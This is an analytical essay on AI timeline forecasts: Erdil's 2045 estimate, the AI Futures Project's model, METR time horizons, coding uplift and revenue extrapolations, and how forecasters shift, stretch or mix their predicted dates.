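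Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

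The sevenfold ratio looks close to Erdil's tenfold partly because OpenAI's pretraining had been improving so slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from reasoning and other later stages of training.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AIs doing research. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and released a model, code-named Spud, that combined two years of human research. OpenAI would then have caught up on computation. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing.

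Raschka would like the same record plotted against training computation instead of time. That would help decide between the explanations, because if loss fell only as fast as computation grew, the plot would show no acceleration in software. Erdil's criterion also requires the stock of chips to stay nearly constant, so a jump caused by a bigger training run would not count.

The measurement itself has problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

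Broader measures of ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which loss does not measure. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining has started to improve quickly again, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

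### From a twofold pace to a tenfold one

Anthropic's doubling may imply that its researchers are working far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through more training computation and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Computation still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three and improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
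2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If both matter equally and σ is 1, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the third step is a rough guess.

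Anthropic may therefore be at two to three times the old pace on Erdil's measure, which counts only algorithms. By the rule in Cotra's second step, reaching ten times the old pace would require a 100-fold speed-up of labour, and more once the easy ideas had gone. A tenfold speed-up of labour would be only halfway to 100-fold on a logarithmic scale.

The doubling is evidence against the most pessimistic view of how much chips limit progress. If σ were near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, AI labour could hardly have sped up progress at all. But the doubling doesn't rule out a ceiling below tenfold. With σ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 on computation, ten times the labour gives 3.6 times the research effort, close to the 3.2 in Cotra's model, where σ = 1. Today's evidence fits both models, but they differ more at 100 times the labour. Cotra's then gives ten times the effort, while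 the model with σ = 0.5 gives 4.8 times and can never exceed 5.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that *r* is above 1. AI assistance could raise the pace once, after which progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even if computation grew no faster, and an average over one year can't show that. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life".

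*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports what may be the most relevant finding: METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This directly challenges Erdil's second objection. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's finding without checking it.

### How one question moves the date by 18 years

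Erdil's date of 2045 is about 18 years away. If all that remains is AI research that would take 18 years at the old pace, the date depends only on how fast that research goes from December 2026 onward.

| Pace of progress | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 18 | About 2045 |
| Twice as fast | 9 | End of 2035 |
| Twice as fast now, and doubling every year | 2.9 | Late 2029 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.8 | Autumn 2028 |

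A steady doubling makes the forecast nine years earlier, but still well after the earliest forecasts. To get close to 2027, a forecaster has to expect the acceleration to continue or think that less research remains than Erdil does.

The calculation exaggerates the effect in one respect, because some of the delay Erdil expects comes from the need for chips and investment, and faster software progress doesn't build chip factories. But an explosion would also reduce the number of chips needed. Ten doublings of software efficiency would let the same chips do about a thousand times as much work, more than enough to remove the shortage that Erdil's comparison with brains implies.

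A tenfold software acceleration accounts for at most a third of the chance Erdil gives to full automation of remote work by 2035. He puts that chance at 30%, and the chance of such an acceleration in the same decade at 10%. If the acceleration always led to full automation by 2035, it would account for 10 of the 30 percentage points. The other 20 would come from the 90% of futures without it, where the chance of automation would be about 22%.

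Now suppose he raised the 10% to 36% and changed nothing else. His probability of full automation by 2035 would be

0.36 + 0.64 × 22% = 50%

and his median would move from 2045 to 2035. He could accept every figure in his revenue forecast and still lose ten years by changing his mind about the software loop. For a median of 2027, he would also have to believe that AI is about to take over the research.

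## How the shorter forecasts are calculated

The AI Futures Project believes that AI is about to take over the research, and no other group with short timelines has explained its calculation so fully. Its AI Futures Model is a simulation that anyone can run online with their own numbers. The dates depend heavily on how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder (AC). Nobody can look this up, so the group estimates it from METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company.

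### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks a leading AI company over time. More chips, more human labour and better algorithms all improve the company's AI. The model combines their effects into a single measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computation for training, and its algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, its effective compute grows ninefold.

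Progress in the model then goes round in a cycle:

1. The level of effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do, and so how quickly the company can program its experiments.
2. The research taste of the staff and the AI determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
3. Coding labour, taste and the chips available for experiments together determine the research effort.
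4. Research effort improves the algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
5. The company trains a new AI with the better algorithms, and effective compute rises.

Until August 2026, the model left out the training run in the last step, so the company benefited from each improvement immediately. Adding the run made very fast progress less likely.

Before AC arrives, AI helps research mainly by writing code. Afterwards, more code helps less and less because experiments also need chips. The pace of progress then depends mostly on research taste, which is harder to measure than coding ability. Lifland's central guess is that the best researchers have about four times the taste of the median researcher. He raised this from 3.7 because of unpublished results from another organisation.

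Since many inputs are guesses, the group gives each one a range and runs the simulation many times, drawing new values from those ranges each time. The probability of AC by 2030 is the share of runs in which AC arrives by then.

### What METR measures

A time horizon describes a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success to that time. The curve has the form

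P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

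A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times the present horizon. The horizon would reach that length after 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, in September 2027. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, in October 2028.

Few companies would replace their programmers with an AI that fails half the time. When GPT-5 came out, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If that ratio of 5.5 still holds, requiring 80% success adds two and a half doublings, or nine months, to the forecast. Higher standards add much more. GPT-5's ratio implies that *b* is about 0.8, which makes the 99% horizon about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about six minutes, if the curve holds that far out.

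The table extends the November figures to longer tasks. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Human time for the task | 50% success | 80% success | 80% success, doublings getting shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | September 2027 | May 2028 | February 2028 |
| 1 year | October 2028 | June 2029 | September 2028 |
| 3 years | March 2029 | December 2029 | November 2028 |
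| 10 years | September 2029 | June 2030 | January 2029 |

Forecasters disagree widely about which row counts as AC. Those who think real programming is much messier than METR's tasks require a longer horizon. For a similar milestone in the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, one forecaster chose a month and a half and Lifland chose ten years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the present pace, this change brings the date forward by about six months.

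The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the choice of row in the table. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. A return to that pace would move the date for a one-year horizon at 80% success from June 2029 to December 2031. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's November figure matches the article's estimate of about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not shown up yet.

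### How good the measurements are

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has therefore relied on estimated human times. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

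ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the present pace this would move the forecast by only a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

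Equal multiples of human time also don't add equal difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the years when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range will make progress look too fast. The best models had passed that range by March 2025. Outside it, Fithian found that equal multiples of human time add roughly equal difficulty, so growth since then is better evidence of the pace of progress.

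### The curve that reaches infinity

The last column of the table uses the most disputed assumption in the *AI 2027* model. Its forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling took 10% less time. If *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *T* is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon after time *t* is

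*H*(*t*) = *H*₀(1 − α*t*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*/α. With *T* = 3.6 months and α = 0.1, that happens after 36 months, in November 2029. Erdil's revenue curve has the same structure, except that his doublings get 43% longer each time instead of 10% shorter.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the date when this curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon or the horizon required. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. The forecasters had also fixed α at 10%, without a range or an explanation, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

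They had two reasons to expect the trend to bend upward. First, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, they thought that moving from one-month to two-month tasks might need fewer new skills than moving from one day to two. titotal doubted the second reason, because an amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job needs somebody with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. The first argument is sound, but it implies only that the trend must bend at some point if AI is ever to surpass people at everything. The bend could come next year or in 2050.

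Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and defended the model as the least bad one available. But titotal wanted strong conceptual or empirical support before anyone based decisions on a model. Another participant agreed with the criticism of the curve in *The practical value of flawed models*, and had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

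More data may not show in time whether the horizon is doubling steadily or accelerating. Starting from 27 hours, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 270 hours after one year, and the accelerating curve gives about 390. That difference would be hard to detect because METR's intervals for single models are wide. After two years, steady doubling gives 1.4 working years and the accelerating curve gives nearly 19. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) adds that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so a curve that bends upwards on METR's scale need not mean that ability is accelerating.

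By August 2026 the group had accepted part of this criticism. Lifland and colleagues wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting AC, because nobody knows which horizon AC requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve. They therefore added the other two methods.

### Tasks that can be scored

METR can only include tasks whose results somebody can score, and AI does best on that kind of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

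METR tried to correct for this in its November update by adding tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests for AI is part of AI research, so the models' failure to design useful ones is evidence against SAR in 2027 as well as against the automation of other jobs.

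*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. For the best models on 1 September, extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR measured 27 hours at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, that means about 5 hours at 80%, or 25 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, he got ratios of 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If 15% were, AI would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short even if it handled long tasks well.

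A gap of 33 times is still far larger than the two or three times that Greenblatt estimated in March for ordinary tasks at AI companies. If the gap stays at 33 times, real work lags METR's tasks by five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and if that continues, the lag will keep growing.

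### Coding uplift

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the forecasters extend the extra speed, uplift minus one. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20x when AC arrives. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19:

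log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. In the full model's median case, the uplift at AC is 32x, which would add three and a half months. An error in the endpoint therefore changes the forecast much less than it does with time horizons.

The starting point is harder to agree on. In a survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4x on average. METR measured 1.04x to 1.2x in a controlled study published in February. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in a study that would sometimes bar them from using it. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

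| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of METR's measurement | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | High end of METR's measurement | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

All four rows assume a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. METR's measurement was six months old in August, and counting from February instead brings its dates forward to November 2029 and November 2028. Replacing the staff survey with the measurement that gives the latest date therefore moves the forecast for AC back by a little over two years.

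The five-month doubling time has weaker support, because it comes mostly from the same survey. In seven months the staff's estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this to about three and a half months to correct for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed in the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But if they exaggerated more in April than seven months before, which is possible because excitement about AI was growing at the company, the estimated doubling time would be too short. If the doubling time were ten months, AC would arrive around March 2030, even starting from 2x.

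### Revenue, with an earlier answer than Erdil's

The third method uses the same kind of data as Erdil's forecast but starts from the leading AI developer's revenue instead of Nvidia's. The group relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, and in August the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The group expected growth to slow soon, so it used five- to sevenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is a little below that range.

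They then guess how much the leading company will earn when AC arrives. This threshold can be far below Erdil's $20 trillion, because AC only requires AI that can replace a few thousand programmers inside one company, which could happen before AI revenue matches the wages of all the world's remote workers. The table starts from Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion and uses $1 trillion only as an example of a lower threshold.

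| Revenue required | Fivefold growth every year | Growth slows by 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| $20 trillion | April 2030 | End of 2042 |

Revenue reaches the lower threshold less than two years before the higher one if growth is steady, but more than thirteen years before it with Erdil's slowdown. Someone could therefore expect AC in 2029 and full automation of remote work in the 2040s based on a single revenue curve.

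The larger disagreement is about the slowdown. In the December 2025 account of their model, the group's members used a simple extrapolation to estimate that AI companies' revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, five times Erdil's threshold, at the end of 2031. They gave this estimate some weight but not much, partly because every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off. Erdil expects a slowdown for the same reason.

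### Do three methods count as three?

The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date for AC. The agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. Lifland and colleagues call the agreement "somewhat encouraging".

Agreement among the three methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If each method has a typical error of 12 months, the average of the three has a typical error of about 7 months when the errors are independent, but about 11 months when they have a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than one method.

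The three methods' errors are probably closely related, because each method estimates the effective compute that AC requires and puts it into the same simulation, with the same forecasts of chips and algorithms. If the simulation overestimates how fast effective compute will grow, all three dates are too early. The data are also related, since better coding agents lengthen horizons, speed up engineers and bring in much of Anthropic's revenue.

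The same people also chose the inputs for every method, and the group acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. A forecaster who already expects AC in about 2028 can get that date from all three methods in good faith, because a horizon of one year, an uplift of 20x and a fairly low revenue threshold will all seem reasonable. Kokotajlo and Lifland both used all three methods, yet their final medians were 26 months apart. Some of that gap comes from adjustments they made afterwards, but it still suggests that the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of method.

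Other people's models are not always independent either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers used a simplified version of the AI Futures Model to forecast nearly full automation of AI research. If the two models agreed, that would mainly show that the simplification worked.

### How the group got to 2027

In November the group switched from forecasting AC to forecasting SAR and used several simpler calculations alongside the model. These calculations use the 1.7x speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report about Anthropic.

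| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

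The last method is the most aggressive and the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues left the August model unchanged but kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the chance of a speed-up that large had been less than 4%. The remaining runs are therefore unusual. In them, AI's research taste in September typically already matched that of a median human researcher.

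Discarding runs is the right procedure if the model is sound. But an observation that a model considers so unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose the forecasters had begun with a 10% suspicion that it was badly wrong, and that a wrong model of this sort would make such a speed-up 40% likely. After seeing it, they should put the chance that the model is wrong at

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%

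The group looked for what had gone wrong with its model but reached no firm conclusion. The problem is a reason to favour the simpler methods, which give dates five to sixteen months after February 2027. It isn't by itself a reason to favour later dates, because a wrong model could err in either direction.

The 1.7x figure is also uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, and the filter would keep a very different set of runs. Mowshowitz warns that some people are overreacting to the report, though he also thinks many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

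### From coding to every remote job

None of the three methods measures how far AC is from an AI that can do every remote job. The model also forecasts TED-AI, but it does so by converting skill at AI research into general ability, and the group describes that conversion as very rough.

The shorter forecasts rely on the research loop to close this gap. Erdil thinks that loop is unlikely to take off, so he could accept that AC will arrive in May 2028 and still keep his date of 2045. The two sides therefore needn't disagree about AC, the model's most carefully estimated milestone.

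## Ways of adjusting a forecast, and what each does to the numbers

When Patel asked Besiroglu for his date, Besiroglu gave two ways of moving Erdil's date earlier, "by five years or by 20%", as if they were equivalent. They nearly were in April 2025, because Erdil's date of 2045 was 20 years away. Moving it five years earlier gives 2040, and cutting the wait by 20% gives 2041. For most other forecasts, the two rules give quite different dates. Forecasters also adjust in other ways, some of which barely change the median but greatly change the chance of a very early or very late date.

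### Years and percentages

The two rules agree only when the event is 25 years away, because 20% of 25 is five.

| Original wait | Five years earlier | 20% less time | 20% faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Impossible | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 8 years | 8.3 years |
| 20 years | 15 years | 16 years | 16.7 years |
| 25 years | 20 years | 20 years | 20.8 years |
| 40 years | 35 years | 32 years | 33.3 years |

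Shortening a two-year forecast by 20% moves the date about five months earlier, while subtracting five years puts it three years in the past. Besiroglu's two rules therefore suit a forecast about as long as Erdil's, and nobody could apply both to the AI Futures Project's dates.

The percentage applies to the time remaining, so the result depends on when the forecaster calculates it. Taking 20% off the 20 years between April 2025 and Erdil's date of April 2045 gives April 2041. In December 2026, his date is 18 years and four months away, and the same reduction gives August 2041. If Erdil keeps his date, a forecaster who keeps taking 20% off the remaining time will have to move their own date later by about two and a half months every year.

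Cutting the time by 20% is also a bigger change than speeding up progress by 20%. If progress is 20% faster, work that would have taken 20 years takes 20 / 1.2 = 16.7 years. Cutting the time by 20%, to 16 years, requires progress to be 25% faster. The difference grows with larger adjustments, since halving the time requires double the pace and cutting it by 90% requires ten times the pace.

Besiroglu adjusted only the median. Subtracting years from the whole forecast causes a problem. Erdil's figures fit a simple curve with the same chance of full automation every year. Moving every date on that curve five years earlier implies a 16% chance that AI had already automated all remote work when Besiroglu spoke. A forecaster could discard that 16% and scale up the rest, but on this curve that gives back Erdil's original forecast, with a median of 2045. Shortening the time to every date by 20%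 avoids the problem and raises the chance of automation within ten years from 29% to 35%.

### Shifting and stretching

Let P(*t*) be the chance that an event happens within *t* years. Shifting the forecast *s* years later replaces P(*t*) with P(*t* − *s*), so every date moves by *s* years. Stretching the forecast by a factor *k* replaces P(*t*) with P(*t*/*k*), so distant dates move further than near ones. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo shifted the dates from his group's model one year later, which moved his median for AC from 2029 to 2030.

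Lifland's adjustment in April 2025 looks more like a stretch. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone slightly harder than AC. Lifland gave more weight to the model that started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimated how long AI would take to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. With his inputs, that model's median was December 2028, but the median of his own forecast was 2030.

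If 2030 means the middle of the year, as it does in the AI Futures Project's plots, Lifland lengthened the median wait from 44 months to about 63, or by a factor of 1.4. The medians are consistent with either shifting or stretching the forecast, but the 10% dates suggest he stretched it. The model's 10% date was December 2025, eight months away. Shifting it by 19 months gives July 2027, while stretching the wait by a factor of 1.4 gives March 2026. Lifland's published 10% date was 2026.

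The other forecasters in the same document also chose later dates than their model results. Nikola Jurkovic moved from 2027 to 2028, and a group from the forecasting company FutureSearch moved from 2032 to 2033. Each added a year, which lengthened Jurkovic's predicted wait by about 44% but FutureSearch's by only 14%. To copy one of these adjustments, a reader would need to know whether the forecaster meant to add a fixed number of years or a percentage of the wait.

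A forecaster may also adjust the dates for two milestones in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model was too slow after AC because it leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy. His adjustments narrowed the gap between the two medians by about three years. TED-AI is much closer to full automation of remote work than AC is, so by his reasoning, applying his AC adjustment to a forecast of remote work would move the date in the wrong direction.

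Lifland made changes in the same two directions in August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. He again lengthened the wait for AC, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model. He also suspected that a shortage of training data could slow AI down, whereas in the model, data improves in step with algorithms. He added less time than in 2025 because he considered the new model better tested.

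Stretching a forecast later also makes it less certain, because the gap between its 10% and 90% dates grows by the same factor as the median wait. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that later forecasts may also be less certain because computing power and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of missing progress would take longer to make up.

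### Changing an input

Kokotajlo made his bigger adjustment of August 2026 before he ran the model, when he raised the doubling time for coding uplift from about three and a half months to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the simple version of the calculation, the wait for AC is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*S*)

where *D* is the doubling time, *S* is today's extra speed (uplift minus one) and *E* is the extra speed when AC arrives. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the longer doubling time moved the date from November 2027 to May 2028.

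Changing *D* multiplies the whole wait by some factor, in this case making it 43% longer, while changing *E* or *S* adds or subtracts a fixed amount of time. For example, if AC required twice as much extra speed, the wait would be one doubling longer, which is five months whether AC is one year away or ten.

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update contains both kinds of change. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he lowered the horizon he required for AC and cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Late 2029 was about 43 months away, and multiplying by 4/5.5 leaves 31. The lower requirement subtracts another six months, which gives May 2028. This is very close to his new median, even though the full model includes much more than these two inputs.

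METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and identifies one that could move AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. A forecaster who sets it by judgement can change the median more than any adjustment that Kokotajlo, Lifland or Halstead made to the model's results.

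Outsiders may also miss an adjustment to an input, because it is already included in the model's result when they see it. Kokotajlo's median already contains some of Lifland's opinion, so anyone who averages their forecasts counts that opinion twice.

### Mixing in a second view

Halstead lowered the model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He thought that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might start to hold back coding, and that unknown problems should make the median later. But early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and he took this as a sign that AC was nearer.

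His new figures are what a forecaster would get by giving the model 80% of the weight and a slower view 20%:

P_adjusted(*t*) = *w* × P_model(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × P_other(*t*)

With *w* = 0.8, the other view must give a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

- January 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- January 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead did not describe his adjustment this way, and other mixtures give the same result. With equal weights, the second view would be a 50% chance of AC by 2030 and 70% by 2035. The second view could have as little as a seventh of the weight, but its chance of AC would then have to be zero before 2030 and only 20% by 2035.

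Writing the change as a mixture turns "too confident" into a claim that people can discuss. In the 80/20 version, Halstead gives a one-in-five chance to a world where AI progresses much more slowly than his model predicts. That world is fairly close to the one Erdil forecasts. The simple curve through Erdil's figures gives a 15% chance of full automation of remote work, a harder milestone than AC, by January 2030 and a 29% chance by January 2035.

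Mixing could also have produced Besiroglu's date. Suppose a forecaster gives 87% of the weight to Erdil's curve and 13% to a view in which AI is certain to automate all remote work before 2041. The median becomes April 2041, the same as if the forecaster had cut Erdil's wait by 20%. But the two methods give different chances of automation before 2028. If the faster view gives a 50% chance, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues now give for TED-AI, the mixture gives 14%, compared with 11% from cutting the wait and 9% from Erdil's own curve.

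### Limits on simulated outcomes

For TED-AI, Halstead changed the simulated runs themselves. He wanted to correct the model's takeoff, the period between AC and TED-AI, in three ways:

1. For each run, he drew a maximum takeoff length from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. If the run's takeoff was longer, he cut it to the maximum. This was a rough allowance for AI speeding up the design and production of chips.
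2. With a probability of 25%, he gave a run a minimum takeoff of six months. Real research may include steps that must happen one after another and that the model leaves out.
3. He gave some runs more weight than others, so that the dates for AC matched his adjusted forecast.

The caps reduce the number of takeoffs longer than ten years to a quarter of what the model produced, and the number longer than five years to half. Halstead wrote that accounting for faster chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Whether halving their number makes them that unlikely depends on how common they were. If they had a 40% chance in the original model, they would still have a 20% chance after the caps. The minimum lengthens a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months. Neither limit affects takeoffs of between six months and two years, so if the model's median takeoff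 was in that range, the median did not change.

The third step reweights the model's runs to match Halstead's figures for 2030 and 2035. It is the least visible step but may matter as much as the others. Each run in which AC arrives by January 2030 counts as 0.86 of a run, each run in which it arrives after January 2035 counts as two, and the runs in between keep their weight. In the group's model, late coding automation tends to go with a slow takeoff, so doubling the weight of the late runs also makes slow takeoffs more common and partly undoes the effect of the caps.

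In November, Lifland and colleagues used an extreme version of the same technique by giving zero weight to every run that did not match the 1.7x speed-up. They also tried a stricter filter that required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 as well. This gave later dates for SAR because it removed many of the runs that reached 1.7x by November, which had been accelerating faster than the two speed-ups imply.

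### The same median with different tails

The table applies four adjustments to one invented forecast made in December 2026. Its median is six years away, and the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. That puts the chance of full automation at 10% by August 2028 and 90% by mid-2048.

| Adjustment | Median | Chance by December 2029 | Chance after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
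| None | December 2032 | 24% | 12% |
| Shift two years later | December 2034 | 4% | 15% |
| Stretch every wait by a third | December 2034 | 16% | 19% |
| Widen (standard deviation of 1.5) | December 2032 | 32% | 22% |
| Mix with 20% weight on a slower view | Early 2034 | 22% | 20% |

The slower view in the last row has a 20-year median and the same chance of arrival every year, like the curve through Erdil's figures.

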